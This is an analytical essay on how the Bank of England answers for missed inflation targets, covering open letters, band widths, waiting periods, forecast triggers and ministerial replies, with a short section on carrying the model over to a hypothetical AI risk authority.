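# When an expert body misses a politically set target: explanation duties, hearings and government overrides, from central banks to AI risk

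## What it means to delegate a target, and what can follow when it is missed

Delegating a target splits a public task between elected politicians and specialists. The politicians set the target, which is the outcome they want, usually expressed as a number. An expert body then chooses the means of reaching it, called instruments, such as the interest rate for a central bank or perhaps a licence condition for a safety regulator. A body that may choose its instruments but not its target has operational independence. The government states the target, and what the body must do if it misses the target, in a document that the British call the remit. A miss is an outcome outside the range that the government has said it will accept without explanation.

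Most of the experience with missed targets comes from central banks whose job is to keep inflation low. Britain is a good place to start because ministers and the Bank of England divided the work cleanly and on a known date.

### The British settlement of 1997–98

The British government adopted an inflation target in 1992, after sterling left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, but until May 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, still set interest rates himself after hearing the Bank of England's advice. On 6 May 1997, days after Labour won a general election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, wrote to the Bank's Governor, Eddie George, to say that the Bank would now set rates to meet the government's target. Within a year Parliament put this arrangement into law in the Bank of England Act 1998. The Act requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject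 to that, to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, trace this ranking of objectives to the Maastricht Treaty, which gave the European Central Bank nearly the same one.

The Act gives no figure for price stability. According to HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit*, the finance ministry must define the term at least once in every twelve-month period, and the Chancellor does so in a letter to the Governor. In *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, Reeves (2024) wrote that price stability "shall be taken to consist of" inflation of 2% a year on the Consumer Prices Index (CPI).

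*The Bank of England Act* (Rodgers, 1998) gives the first inflation target under the Act as 2.5%, on an index of retail prices that excludes mortgage interest. The previous government's target had been "2.5% or less", so dropping "or less" meant that inflation below 2.5% also counted as a miss. Because the Act did not set the figure, later Chancellors could change both the index and the number by letter. *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (ABC Money, 2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, reconfirmed the target of 2% on the CPI in October 2026 and called it symmetric.

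The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee makes the decision. It has nine members, five from the Bank and four from outside, with one vote each. A Treasury official may attend and speak but has no vote. Legally, the committee's independence rests on section 10 of the 1998 Act, which excludes monetary policy from the Treasury's general power, held since 1946, to direct the Bank "in the public interest". The Treasury had never used that power, but Salib and Ghazaleh treat its removal as crucial because the threat of a direction can influence a committee even if the Treasury never issues one.

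The European Central Bank, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve have more than operational independence, because each sets its own numerical inflation target. George did not want this power, and told a House of Lords committee that his colleagues preferred the government to set the target. That preference is understandable, since they would not have to defend a target they had not chosen.

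### Why a government would give the decision away

A cut in interest rates tends to raise spending and employment fairly soon, while much of the effect on prices arrives later. A minister facing an election can therefore get the benefit before the vote and the inflation afterwards. Firms and workers who expect this will raise prices and wages in advance, and the country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs. *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis* (Lastra, 2025) compares independence to Ulysses being tied to the mast, because the government restrains itself while it is still thinking clearly. In the months before the May 1997 election, the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, repeatedly rejected the Bank's advice to raise rates. That fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since a minister can also honestly disagree with a forecast. Labour felt electoral pressure too. Ed Balls, then Brown's adviser,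 later recalled that the party kept independence out of its campaign for fear that opponents would present it as a vote for higher interest rates.

The objection to delegation is democratic. Margaret Thatcher rejected a proposal for an independent Bank from her Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, in 1988 because she thought people would see it as an abdication, and the Treasury considered and dropped the idea four times between 1988 and 1993. Letting ministers set the target meets much of her objection, because voters can still punish them for choosing the wrong rate of inflation. But when prices jump, the unelected committee also decides how quickly to bring inflation back, which is a political sort of choice because a faster return usually means more lost output and more people out of work. Lastra concludes that a delegated power of this kind needs clear boundaries and a way of holding its users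 to account.

The record since 1997 supports delegation, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest. The Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), which launched a parliamentary inquiry, reports that CPI inflation has averaged 2.5% since independence, against 7.3% between 1967 and 1997. The earlier period includes the high inflation of the 1970s. It also includes almost five years in which ministers had an inflation target but still set rates themselves, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of delegating from the effect of having a target. According to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026), the Bank has also accepted in evidence to MPs that inflation has been well above 2% for much of the past five years.

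### Five things that can follow a miss

When an expert body misses its target, people in public debate often fail to distinguish between an explanation, questioning, consequences for individuals, an override and a change of the target. Different people control each of these, and the effect on the body ranges from brief embarrassment to the loss of its role.

Having to explain a miss is the mildest of the five consequences. If inflation is more than 1 percentage point away from target in either direction, the Governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor, who replies. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the Governor must give the reasons for the miss, the committee's response and how long it expects the return to target to take. The Bank keeps all its powers but loses some room for manoeuvre, because critics can later hold it to the date it gave. In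 the British system, this is also the only one of the five consequences that follows automatically when a numerical threshold is crossed, whereas someone has to decide to use each of the others.

Parliament is responsible for questioning the Bank of England, and does so whether or not the Bank has missed its target. The Treasury Committee's *Bank of England Monetary Policy Reports* (2026) announced a session for 8 September 2026, with the Governor and other members of the Monetary Policy Committee due to discuss the decision to hold the interest rate at 3.75%. MPs cannot change the rate, but they can make individual members defend their votes, because the Bank publishes how each member voted. The consequences are mostly reputational, but they can extend to the Bank's independence. In the same month, MPs launched an inquiry into whether that independence still suits the country.

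Power over individual members lies with whoever appoints them. The Chancellor appoints the four outside members and can decline to give one another term. ABC Money reports that the Bank has told MPs this degree of ministerial discretion is somewhat unusual among major advanced economies. Losing one member does modest harm to a committee of nine. The harm is greater if the remaining members start voting with their own reappointment in mind, because that brings back the electoral pressure that delegation removed.

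Section 19 of the 1998 Act gives the Treasury a narrow reserve power to override the Bank by giving it orders on monetary policy. The Treasury can use it only in the public interest and in "extreme economic circumstances", and needs Parliament's approval. Salib and Ghazaleh note that the Treasury has never used this power, and that using it would suspend the Bank's monetary policy objectives. The Bank would lose its discretion during that time, and nobody could fairly ask it to explain the results of an interest rate it hadn't chosen. They compare eight central banks and find that governments have an override in Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Canada and China, but not over the European Central Bank, the Bank of Japan or the Federal Reserve. An override is therefore a common feature of delegation but not a necessary one. The British power doesn't legally depend on a missed target, so a government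 could in principle use it with inflation exactly on target.

Last, the government can change the target. In Britain the Chancellor can do this alone every year. In Canada the government and the central bank do it by agreement every five years. New Zealand's parliament changed the objective itself, adding employment alongside price stability in 2019 and removing it after a change of government in 2023. The harm to the expert body is harder to see here, because a looser target seems to make its job easier. But if a government raises the target after a run of high inflation, inflation that missed the old target can meet the new one without anyone having acted to lower it, and the public may reasonably expect the government to do the same next time. The body then has to work harder to persuade people that it is committed to the new target.

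Perhaps for that reason, recent governments have mostly kept their inflation targets even when inflation was above them. Jeremy Hunt kept the UK's 2% target in November 2023, after inflation had exceeded it for more than two years and peaked at 11.1% (Gulliver-Needham, *Chancellor Hunt reaffirms commitment to BoE's 2% inflation target*). Canada renewed its own 2% target in November 2026, when the latest monthly inflation figure was 3.1% (Lord, 2026, *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*). The Bank of England opposes any change to the UK target.

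### Answering for the outcome and answering for the decisions

An expert body can miss its target without having done its job badly, and a miss is weaker evidence of poor performance than it looks.

In April 2026 the Bank of England (2026) wrote a letter explaining why CPI inflation had reached 3.3% in March, although its February report had shown domestic price and wage pressures easing. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledged the Bank's projection that inflation would dip and then return to 3.3% in the third quarter because of energy costs from the Iran war. The Bank's interest rate does not affect the price of imported gas, so that part of the miss was bad luck. But the committee was responsible for its decisions to hold the rate at 3.75% in the summer and raise it to 4% in November, and critics can examine those decisions on the information the members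 had at the time.

A body can also meet its target through luck, and people seldom ask about that. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be more than a point from target perhaps 40% to 60% of the time, yet the first open letter did not come until ten years after independence. If each of those years were an independent draw, the chance of ten years without such a miss would be about 0.6% at Bean's lower figure (0.6^10) and about 0.01% at his higher one. Inflation is persistent, so real years are not independent. But even if the decade amounted to only five independent draws, the chance would be at most 8% at the lower figure.

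Good luck is therefore a poor explanation for the clean record, and Bean's odds were probably wrong for that decade. The new committee may have been more skilful than he had allowed for, or the shocks may have been smaller than in the past, and the record alone cannot show which. The Bank's recent evidence to MPs treats those early years as benign, which suggests that smaller shocks were at least partly responsible. What happened when larger shocks arrived suggests the same. UA.News' *Bank of England defends its independence ahead of parliamentary review*, relaying the newspaper City A.M., gives the Bank's forecast that average inflation will have been above 2% in every year from 2021 to 2027. Seven years on the same side of a symmetric target is hard to put down to chance alone, though with a pandemic and two wars, misses above and below the target were not equally likely. MoneyAge's *'Reforms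 are vital' to BoE performance, Economic Affairs Committee says* reports that the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee thought the Bank and other central banks had made errors and should learn from them, but still wanted the Bank to remain independent.

British institutions already judge conduct separately from results. Rodgers explains that the 1998 Act required the Bank's non-executive directors to keep the Monetary Policy Committee's procedures under review, including whether it collected the regional and industry information it needed. In a judicial review, judges likewise focus on how a public body reached a decision and largely leave its substance alone. English courts have never ruled directly on one of the Bank's monetary policy decisions, and a claimant would struggle to show the personal interest needed to bring a case, because interest rates affect everybody.

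The clearest recent case of a person leaving office comes from a different expert body, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official fiscal forecasts. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) notes that critics had been attacking the office's forecasts before its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned. His resignation, however, followed a security failure that let outsiders into one of the office's reports before publication.

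Anyone drafting rules for a missed target has to decide whether to judge the outcome or the members' conduct at each step. Penalties based on the outcome alone will punish or spare members according to luck, and give them a reason to pursue the target however many jobs are lost. Reviewing conduct alone is also inadequate, because a committee can follow every procedure and still be wrong year after year. A miss should therefore require an explanation and an examination of the decisions, and any consequences for individuals should depend on what the examination finds. Decisions should also be examined on a regular timetable when the target is met, since otherwise careless ones that happened to turn out well will never be reviewed.

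### Carrying the idea over to AI

An AI risk authority would be a public body that chooses and applies rules to keep the risk from artificial intelligence within a limit set by politicians. That limit would be its target, and its instruments might include licensing conditions. The nearest equivalent in current British practice is HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter of 28 October 2026 to the Bank's committee that oversees financial stability. In it, Healey called a better understanding of AI risks critical to the technology's safe adoption. According to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026), he also asked the committee to consider risks from frontier AI models and from agentic applications, meaning software that acts with some autonomy. That request does not set a numerical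 target.

It is unconfirmed whether any existing body already has a numerical AI risk target, so a drafter should search for one first. If there is none, the design has to be argued from precedents like the Bank's, and the problem of luck gets worse. Inflation figures come out every month, but a limit on rare disasters might not be visibly missed for decades, however carelessly the authority behaved. The authority would therefore have to be judged far more on the quality of its decisions.

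## Deciding when a miss requires an explanation

Anyone drafting an explanation duty must decide what to measure, who measures it, how far the figure may stray and in which direction, how long it may stay there, and when the body must explain itself again. The British remit covers nearly all of this. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England* summarises the version set in October 2026. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below target in a single month, the Governor must write a letter and publish it with the minutes of the next Monetary Policy Committee meeting. The target is 2% and inflation is published to one decimal place, so a letter is required when the rate is 3.1% or higher, or 0.9% or lower. If inflation is still more than a point from target after three months, the Governor must write again.

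There are few comparable foreign models, since the Bank has told MPs that the open letter procedure is relatively uncommon, according to ABC Money. India and Brazil are understood to require an explanation only after a sustained miss. In India, inflation must be outside a range of 2% to 6% for three consecutive quarters. In Brazil, since 2025, it must be more than 1.5 percentage points from 3% for six consecutive months. Both descriptions are unconfirmed, so a drafter should check the legal texts before borrowing from either model.

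### What to measure, and who should measure it

The safest measure is the outcome politicians care about, because a proxy can mislead. In the early 1980s the British government had targets for the growth of the money supply. Bean (2003), in *Inflation Targeting*, recalls that the target for broad money growth was 7–11% in 1980 and 6–10% in 1981, while actual growth was 18.4% and 16.3%. Judged by those figures alone, policy was far too loose. But sterling rose by around a quarter, output fell by more than 3% and inflation then dropped sharply, as one would expect from tight policy. A Governor required to explain the missed money target would have had to explain why policy was too loose when the economy showed signs of tight policy.

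Choosing inflation still leaves the choice of index. When Bean spoke in October 2003, the government was planning to move the target from the original retail prices index to the CPI. Inflation on the newer index had run about three-quarters of a point lower on average, and in August 2003 the gap was 1.5 points. That is more than the whole distance between the target and a letter. A government that changed the index and left the number alone could therefore create a miss, or get rid of one, without any price having changed. (In the event it lowered the number too, from 2.5% to 2%.)

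The measure also shouldn't move mechanically with the body's own instrument. A rise in interest rates pushes up mortgage bills almost at once, so an index that included them would show higher inflation just when the Bank was trying to reduce it.

Outsiders must also be able to check the number. Bean says the government sets no matching target for output partly because nobody knows with any certainty how much the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. If a trigger depended on such an estimate, people would dispute the estimate each time it mattered.

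In Britain the Office for National Statistics (ONS) produces the inflation figure, and the Bank of England's April 2026 letter began with the date the ONS published it. If the Bank compiled the index itself, a small change of method could turn 3.1% into 3.0% and spare the Governor a letter, and critics would suspect that motive even when the change was sensible. Ministers also have a stake in the figure, because high inflation can embarrass them or give them somebody to blame. So a drafter should ask whether the statistics office is separate from the expert body, and also who appoints its head, who pays for it and who can change its methods.

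### How wide the band should be

The 1-point band looked narrow at the start. Bean estimated in 1998 that inflation would be outside it 40% to 60% of the time, and the Bank's own forecasts also gave good reason to expect letters. Mervyn King, then the Bank's Deputy Governor, told an audience in Belfast that the forecasts published at the outset had put the chance of at least one letter in the first two years at 75%, but none came. King (1999), in *MPC Two Years On*, put the chance for the following two years at one in three, and none came then either.

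Some simple arithmetic shows what Bean's estimate implies. Suppose that inflation is on target on average and that its deviations follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation measures how spread out they are. The share of time that inflation spends outside the band then depends only on the standard deviation and the width of the band. These figures are illustrative:

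| Standard deviation of inflation | Outside a 1-point band | Outside a 1.5-point band | Outside a 2-point band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 1.2 points | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 1.9 points | 60% | 43% | 29% |

Bean's range therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.9 points. Inflation varied much less in the early years. King reported that it stayed between 2.4% and 3.2% from June 1997 to March 1999, against a target of 2.5%. Bean noted that by 2003, three-quarters of the inflation figures had fallen in the central half of the distribution the Bank had forecast two years earlier. If the actual and forecast distributions were both normal and had the same centre, the actual spread was about three-fifths of the forecast one. Reducing a standard deviation of 1.2 points to three-fifths of its size gives 0.7, and the time inflation spends more than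 1 point from target falls from 40% to about 15%.

Well-informed people can be wrong by a factor of two or three about how often a trigger will operate, so a drafter should test a proposed band against both a calm decade and a volatile one.

Widening the band reduces false alarms, which are letters prompted by ordinary fluctuations under a well-run policy, but it also makes a badly run policy harder to notice. If a central bank let inflation average one point above target, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, inflation would be outside a 1-point band about half the time, compared with 5% if the average were on target. Frequent letters would then be strong evidence that something was wrong. With a 2-point band, inflation would be outside only about 2% of the time, so the problem would be almost completely hidden.

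The narrow band works less well in a more volatile economy. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, inflation would be outside the 1-point band 40% of the time under the good policy and 55% under the bad one, a difference that is hard to detect in practice. It would be outside the 2-point band about twice as often under the bad policy (21% of the time) as under the good one (10%). A band of roughly two standard deviations seems a reasonable starting point. Since a false alarm only requires a letter, it is better to set the band slightly too narrow than too wide.

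Changing the band's width doesn't solve the problem of inflation that stays just inside it. If inflation were 2.9% a year for ten years, the Governor of the Bank of England would never have to write a letter of explanation. The remit that Reeves issued in November 2024 states that the thresholds "do not define a target range", and Bean had made the same point about the original rule, but the trigger can't enforce this. A second trigger could, for instance by requiring an explanation if average inflation over five years was more than half a point from target. It would treat the above-target years since 2021 as one long miss, whereas the present rule treats them as separate misses.

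The British rule applies in both directions because inflation that is too low also does harm. King gave the example of employers and workers who agree wages expecting prices to rise by 3%. If prices rise by only 2.5%, labour costs more in real terms than either side intended, and firms employ fewer people. A trigger for high inflation alone would halve the percentages in the table, but the committee would learn that it could undershoot without having to explain itself. A one-sided trigger makes sense where doing better than the target does no harm.

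### How long to wait, and when to ask again

The case for waiting several months is that some misses correct themselves. Whether a wait filters those out depends on how the measure works. *The Inflation Target Five Years On* (King, 1998) points out that a single jump in prices stays in a 12-month inflation rate for a year, because the rate compares prices today with prices a year ago.

Suppose a tax rise lifts the price level by 2.5% in one month and nothing else happens. The 12-month rate will be about 2.5 points above target for twelve months and will then fall back. The British rule requires a letter after the first figure, the Brazilian rule after six months, and the Indian rule, if it uses quarterly averages, after nine to eleven months. All three rules produce a letter about a shock that was always going to drop out of the figures, and the Indian letter would arrive when the episode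 was nearly over. The wait would have to be longer than a year to screen out a shock like this. A shorter wait does screen out rates that hover around the edge of the band and jumps that soon reverse, such as an oil price that rises in spring and falls in summer.

Waiting does more damage when inflation is moving steadily away from the target. If it rises from the target by 0.2 points a month, a British letter is due in the sixth month, with inflation 1.2 points too high. A Brazilian letter is due in the thirteenth month, at 2.6 points. If the rise begins at the start of a quarter, an Indian letter is due after eighteen months, at 3.6 points. The Brazilian and Indian letters come later partly because the bands are wider and partly because the rules require a wait. A drafter who wants fewer letters would usually do better to widen the band than to add a wait, because a large miss then still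 gets an explanation quickly.

Even the British rule has some delay built in. The letters about inflation in April, July and October 2025 came about seven weeks after the end of the month concerned, although the one about March 2026 took only thirty days. By the time the Governor wrote about October's 3.6%, the ONS had already published a figure of 3.2% for November, as the Chancellor's reply acknowledged. The remit sensibly ties the letter to a committee meeting, so that members have time to decide what they will do before the Governor has to explain it. Under the 2024 text, if a figure arrives after a meeting has begun but before the minutes are out, the letter is due within seven days of the figure.

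In his June 2025 *Letter from the Governor to the Chancellor*, Bailey (2025) wrote about inflation of 3.5% in April, and further letters followed at three-month intervals in September and December. Metals Mine's *UK BOE Inflation Letter*, a financial calendar, lists eight letters between September 2023 and September 2026, with none for the fifteen months from March 2024. A three-month interval suits the Bank because its committee prepares a full forecast every quarter, so each letter can draw on new analysis. A body that reviewed its policy once a year would have little to add after three months.

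But the fixed interval has a weakness. If inflation rose from 3.5% to 6% a month after a letter, nothing in the published summary of the rule would require another letter until the three months were up. A drafter could add that a new letter is due whenever the gap widens by another percentage point. The text should also say whether inflation that returns to the band and leaves it again within the three months counts as a new miss or a continuation of the old one.

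### Shocks that the body did not cause

A trigger based on outcomes applies regardless of fault, to shocks such as the 2026 rise in energy prices as much as to the Bank's own mistakes. Demanding an explanation from people who didn't cause the problem can seem unfair and a waste of everyone's time.

The usual reply is that the duty is only to explain. Bean said that a letter should not be seen as a sign that the Bank had failed. That is a correct reading of the rule, but some newspapers will probably report it differently. The reply would also be much harder to defend if a statute called the same miss a "failure".

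A better reply is that after an outside shock the body must still choose between a quick return to target and a smaller loss of output. King described explaining the committee's choice of speed as one of the main purposes of the letters. On this view, the trigger works best when an outside shock causes the miss, which is the situation the objection is about.

How much this matters depends on how much choice the Bank really has. The remit gives the Bank a target without saying how quickly to return to it, so Bean (1998), in *The New UK Monetary Arrangements*, called it an incomplete contract. He was not very worried, because he estimated the lowest volatility of inflation that the Bank could achieve for each level of volatility in output, and found that one combination would suit almost any reasonable government. If so, the speed of return is largely a technical matter and a letter about it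 won't reveal much. But his estimate came before the shocks of the 2020s, and under the 2024 remit, trade-offs are expected to be more significant when shocks are large or long-lasting. Inflation usually leaves the band because of large shocks, so King's argument seems stronger for the cases in which letters are due.

A drafter could instead exempt certain shocks, such as changes in taxes or energy prices. Someone would then have to decide how much of each miss the exempt shock had caused. The expert body would know the most about that share, but would also have a strong incentive to overstate it. It's simpler to require the letter and let the body argue there that a shock caused the miss.

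### Triggers based on forecasts

The more serious weakness of an outcome trigger is that it comes late. Changes in interest rates take up to about two years to have most of their effect on inflation, so a letter about today's figure is partly about decisions made long ago. King noted that a committee that waited for inflation to rise before raising rates would usually be too late to stop it. Arguably, the explanation should come early too, when the forecast leaves the band.

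The British remit already does this in part. The committee must give reasons in its ordinary communications if inflation "is expected to move away from the target", although no threshold applies and no letter is due. This would be an unreliable formal trigger because the committee writes the forecast. Bean described six or seven substantial meetings in each forecasting round, in which members, not staff, settled the main judgements. A member who wanted to avoid a letter would only have to argue for a slightly lower inflation forecast, and could do so without saying anything clearly false.

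The trigger can fail even without such bad faith. The committee sets interest rates to bring inflation back to target, so a forecast that looks far enough ahead will usually show it succeeding. Bean observed that the central forecast for two years ahead had almost always been quite close to target. He thought this was because inflation had rarely strayed far, but the autumn of 2021 suggests that it can happen in worse times too. Castañeda and Romero report in *A plea to enhance the Bank of England's accountability* that, a year before inflation reached 11.1%, the Bank's central forecast was for a peak of 4–5% and a return to target within one or two years. A trigger based on the forecast for the end of those two years would not have required a letter then. A trigger based on the forecast peak would have, but the letter would have greatly understated the problem.

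This was an opinion piece by critics of the Bank, and a bad forecast is not evidence of dishonesty. Between 1998 and 2002 the Bank erred the other way, slightly overestimating inflation. Castañeda and Romero also argue that rapid money growth in 2020 was a warning. It may have been, but the experience of 1980 and 1981 is a good reason not to base a trigger on money growth.

Forecast triggers also produce false alarms. In November 2026 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at around 5% by the middle of 2027. LBC's *Inflation peak will be lower if energy prices stay at recent levels* reports that within weeks the Governor told MPs the peak would be lower if oil and gas prices stayed where they were. If the rule had required a letter whenever the Bank's forecasts made a miss more likely than not, one would have been due in 1997, ten years before inflation left the band.

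Using an outside forecast would solve the conflict of interest but not the other problems. King tracked the inflation expected by outside forecasters and by investors in government bonds, and warned that new rules for pension funds had distorted the bond measure. Outside forecasters may also assume that the central bank will bring inflation back to target, in which case their longer-term forecasts will be close to the target whether or not its current policy is right.

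For inflation, the binding trigger should be the published inflation figure. A forecast of inflation outside the band at any point in the next year could require a shorter explanation in the body's regular report, with other forecasters' figures printed beside its own so that readers can see whether the body is unusually optimistic. But an authority guarding against rare catastrophes can't wait for the outcome, so it would have to rely on earlier signs measured by somebody else.

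## Writing and answering the explanation letter

Once inflation has left the band, the Governor of the Bank of England must write to the Chancellor, and the remit is fairly specific about what he has to cover. HM Treasury's summary of the October 2026 version lists five items:

1. the outlook for inflation, and the reasons it has moved away from target
2. the action the committee is taking
3. the horizon, meaning how long the committee thinks the return to target should take
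4. the trade-off between inflation and output that the committee made when it decided how large and how long a deviation to allow
5. how this approach meets the government's objectives for monetary policy

Reasons and actions are fairly easy to write about. The horizon and the trade-off are harder, because the committee has to admit how much extra inflation it will accept to protect jobs. They are also the easiest items to leave out. The Bank of England's web page for the April 2026 exchange, *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026), describes the duty as explaining why inflation has moved and what the Bank is doing about it, but omits the horizon and the trade-off.

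The timetable is short. The ONS published the March 2026 figure on 22 April, and on 30 April the Bank published the Governor's letter and the Chancellor replied. The August figure came out on 16 September, the day the committee's meeting ended. The remit allows seven days in that case, but the Governor wrote on the 17th and Healey replied the same day, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026). The Governor copies his letter to the chair of the Treasury Committee, and the Chancellor deposits both letters in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament.

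HM Treasury expects "a more meaningful exchange" if the letter is written after the committee has weighed the trade-offs, so a reader should expect the letter to discuss them.

### The letter of April 2026, item by item

Bailey (2026) was most precise about fuel. Petrol had risen from 130 pence a litre in February to around 157 pence in April, and diesel from 141 to 190. Energy directly contributed 0.3 percentage points to March's inflation rate of 3.3%.

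But inflation was 1.3 points above target, and it had already been 3.0% in February, before the war in the Middle East raised petrol prices. The war explains why a letter was due in April, but not most of the gap. Bailey wrote that services prices, which were rising by 4.5% a year, also contributed "materially", but he did not say how much. The Bank had, however, expected much of the pre-war excess to disappear in April, when the previous year's large rises in water bills and vehicle tax dropped out of the annual comparison.

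The table sets his main statements against the five required items.

| Required item | What Bailey wrote | Could anyone check it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook | Inflation to average 3.3% in the third quarter; services inflation to fall to 3.8% by September | Yes, against published figures |
| Reasons | Energy directly added 0.3 points | Yes, from price data |
| Reasons | Indirect effects of energy costs to add about a third of a point by the third quarter | Hardly, because it is an estimate from models |
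| Action | Interest rate held at 3.75% | Yes, the same day |
| Action | The committee "stands ready to act as necessary" | No |
| Horizon | Inflation to return to 2% "sustainably in the medium term" | No, because there is no date |
| Trade-off | Policy set "in a way that helps to sustain growth and employment" | No, because there is no amount |
| Government's objectives | A restatement of the objectives in the Act and the remit | No |

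The forecasts did well. *Britische Inflation steigt überraschend stark auf 3,5 Prozent*, from the Swiss financial site cash.ch, reports inflation of 2.9% in July, 3.1% in August and 3.5% in September, an average of 3.2%. Services inflation had already fallen to 3.4% by August, according to The Irish Times' *UK inflation rose to 3.1% in August* (2026).

These accurate forecasts are less reassuring than they look, because interest rates work too slowly for the committee to have done much in April about inflation in the summer. The credit belongs to the Bank's staff and perhaps to luck. The committee can control inflation in 2027 and 2028, but Bailey gave outsiders nothing to check for those years.

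The date missing from Bailey's letter could be found in the Bank's report that month, which contained three scenarios for energy prices. In *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor*, the economist Ormerod pointed out that inflation stayed above target through 2026 and 2027 in all three. In the worst, with oil at $130 a barrel for the rest of 2026, inflation peaked at 6% and was still above 2% in 2028. Ormerod mocked the idea that eight years above target could count as the medium term. His count is too high, since he himself gives a figure of 1.7% for September 2024, but he is right that the phrase can be stretched. Bailey mentioned the scenarios, and could have added that the committee expected inflation to be back at target in 2028 in two of them and later in the third.

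He did explain the trade-off in plain words, but a month later and to a different audience. HNGN's *BOE Can Temporarily Tolerate Above‑Target Inflation to Support Weak U.K. Economy* (2026) reports his speech to a conference in Reykjavík on 29 May. He said that it was appropriate to tolerate above-target inflation for a while to support activity, given a soft economy and an uncertain shock. He added that this tolerance would weaken if higher energy prices began to feed into wages and other prices. Those two points would have answered the fourth item rather well, and it's hard to see why he didn't give them to the Chancellor in April.

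### Whether earlier forecasts held

Three other exchanges, from before and after April, help to show whether April was typical. On 18 September 2025, Bailey (2025) wrote that inflation would peak at 4.0% that month and that policy would return it "towards the 2% target next year". Inflation peaked at 3.8%, slightly better than he forecast. His second statement is almost impossible to prove wrong, because inflation was 3.8% when he wrote and even the 3.5% of September 2026 is a move "towards" 2%.

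In the next letter, on 18 December 2025, Bailey (2025) made a bolder prediction, telling the Chancellor that inflation should be close to 2% from April. Bailey (2026) repeated this in his annual report, adding that the Bank's central forecast showed inflation staying near the target for the rest of the three-year forecast period. Inflation in April was 2.8%.

The war was probably the main reason. It began about ten weeks after the December letter, and by the end of April the Bank had raised its third-quarter forecast by 1.4 points, mostly because of the direct cost of energy. But part of the error looks domestic. In December Bailey had also passed on a forecast of 4.3% services inflation in March, and the actual figure was 4.5%. He linked some of that strength to restaurant and café prices, which were still catching up with earlier rises in food prices.

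Bailey acknowledged in April that the Bank had expected inflation of around 2%. But he compared the outcome with the Bank's February report and didn't mention that he had told the Chancellor the same thing in December. None of his three letters contains a comparison with the previous one. Readers who want to know whether the Governor's last explanation proved correct have to compare the two letters themselves.

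The September 2026 exchange is harder to judge because the wording of the two letters is unconfirmed. In its statement of the same day, reprinted in Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Erklärung der Bank of England zur Ratssitzung* (2026), the committee again promised to return inflation to 2% in the medium term. In July the Bank had expected inflation to peak at 3.2% in late 2026. By 17 September it thought inflation could reach slightly over 4% in early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Bank of England shifts tone toward rate hikes* (2026).

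Defenders of the Bank's vagueness can point to that summer, when a date given in July might have been obsolete by September and a committee anxious to meet it could have raised rates too sharply. This is a good argument against an unconditional date, but a much weaker one against a date given with its assumptions. If Bailey had written "by 2028 if oil stays below a stated price", readers would have known why the forecast failed if oil later rose above that price, and that something else had gone wrong if the date was missed while oil stayed cheap.

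### What the Chancellor writes back

Reeves disputed nothing in her replies to these letters. In September 2025 she acknowledged Bailey's assessment of the reasons for the miss (HM Treasury, 2025), and she did so again in December.

The Chancellor's reply was more generous than it sounds, because she did not answer two of Bailey's points. His reasons for the overshoot included her own government's increase in employers' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax. In December he also attributed about 0.4 points of the overshoot to administered prices such as water charges and vehicle tax.

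The Chancellor did write about the government's help with prices. Bank staff had estimated that her Budget would lower inflation by about half a percentage point in the second quarter of 2026, then add 0.1 to 0.2 points in 2027 and 2028. Her December reply (HM Treasury, 2025) cited the half-point reduction and called its size a record, but left out the later increase. Her April 2026 reply (HM Treasury, 2026) lists fiscal rules, frozen rail fares, over £50 million for households and firms that heat with oil, and a higher levy on electricity generators.

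Earlier replies seem to have been much the same. In HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2020), Rishi Sunak agreed with the Bank that cheap oil and a weak economy had pulled inflation down to 0.2%. The only factual correction came in June 2025, when Reeves noted that the ONS had overstated April's inflation by 0.1 points (HM Treasury, 2025), though a letter would have been due even without the error. It is unconfirmed whether Healey challenged anything in September 2026, but when the inflation figure came out the day before, he too blamed the war.

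One reason the Chancellor's replies are polite is the timetable. A Chancellor who replies on the same day and refers to points in the letter must have had it or a draft beforehand, but Treasury economists have had little time to test it. Another reason is that a public argument could look like pressure over interest rates. HM Treasury's summary of the remit also lists nothing that the Chancellor's reply has to cover, although the remit sets out five items for the Governor's letter.

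A drafter could limit the reply to stating whether the government accepts the proposed horizon and trade-off, since the target leaves both open. A minister who had accepted a three-year return to target in writing could not easily complain in the second year that the Bank was too slow.

Ministers could use the reply to demand a faster or slower return to target after every miss, which would in effect override the committee. To prevent that, the rule could say that the reply never binds the committee and that a minister who disagrees must change the remit, openly and for the future. Allowing ministers two or three weeks to reply would also help.

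### Public letters and private reports

Brazil's central bank appears to publish its explanations, as the Bank of England does. India is the usual counterexample. After inflation had been above 6% for three consecutive quarters in 2022, the Reserve Bank of India appears to have sent its government the report required by law, explaining why it had missed the target, what it would do and when it expected inflation to return to target, but neither side published it. All of this is unconfirmed, and a drafter should check the Indian statute and whether the report has since been published.

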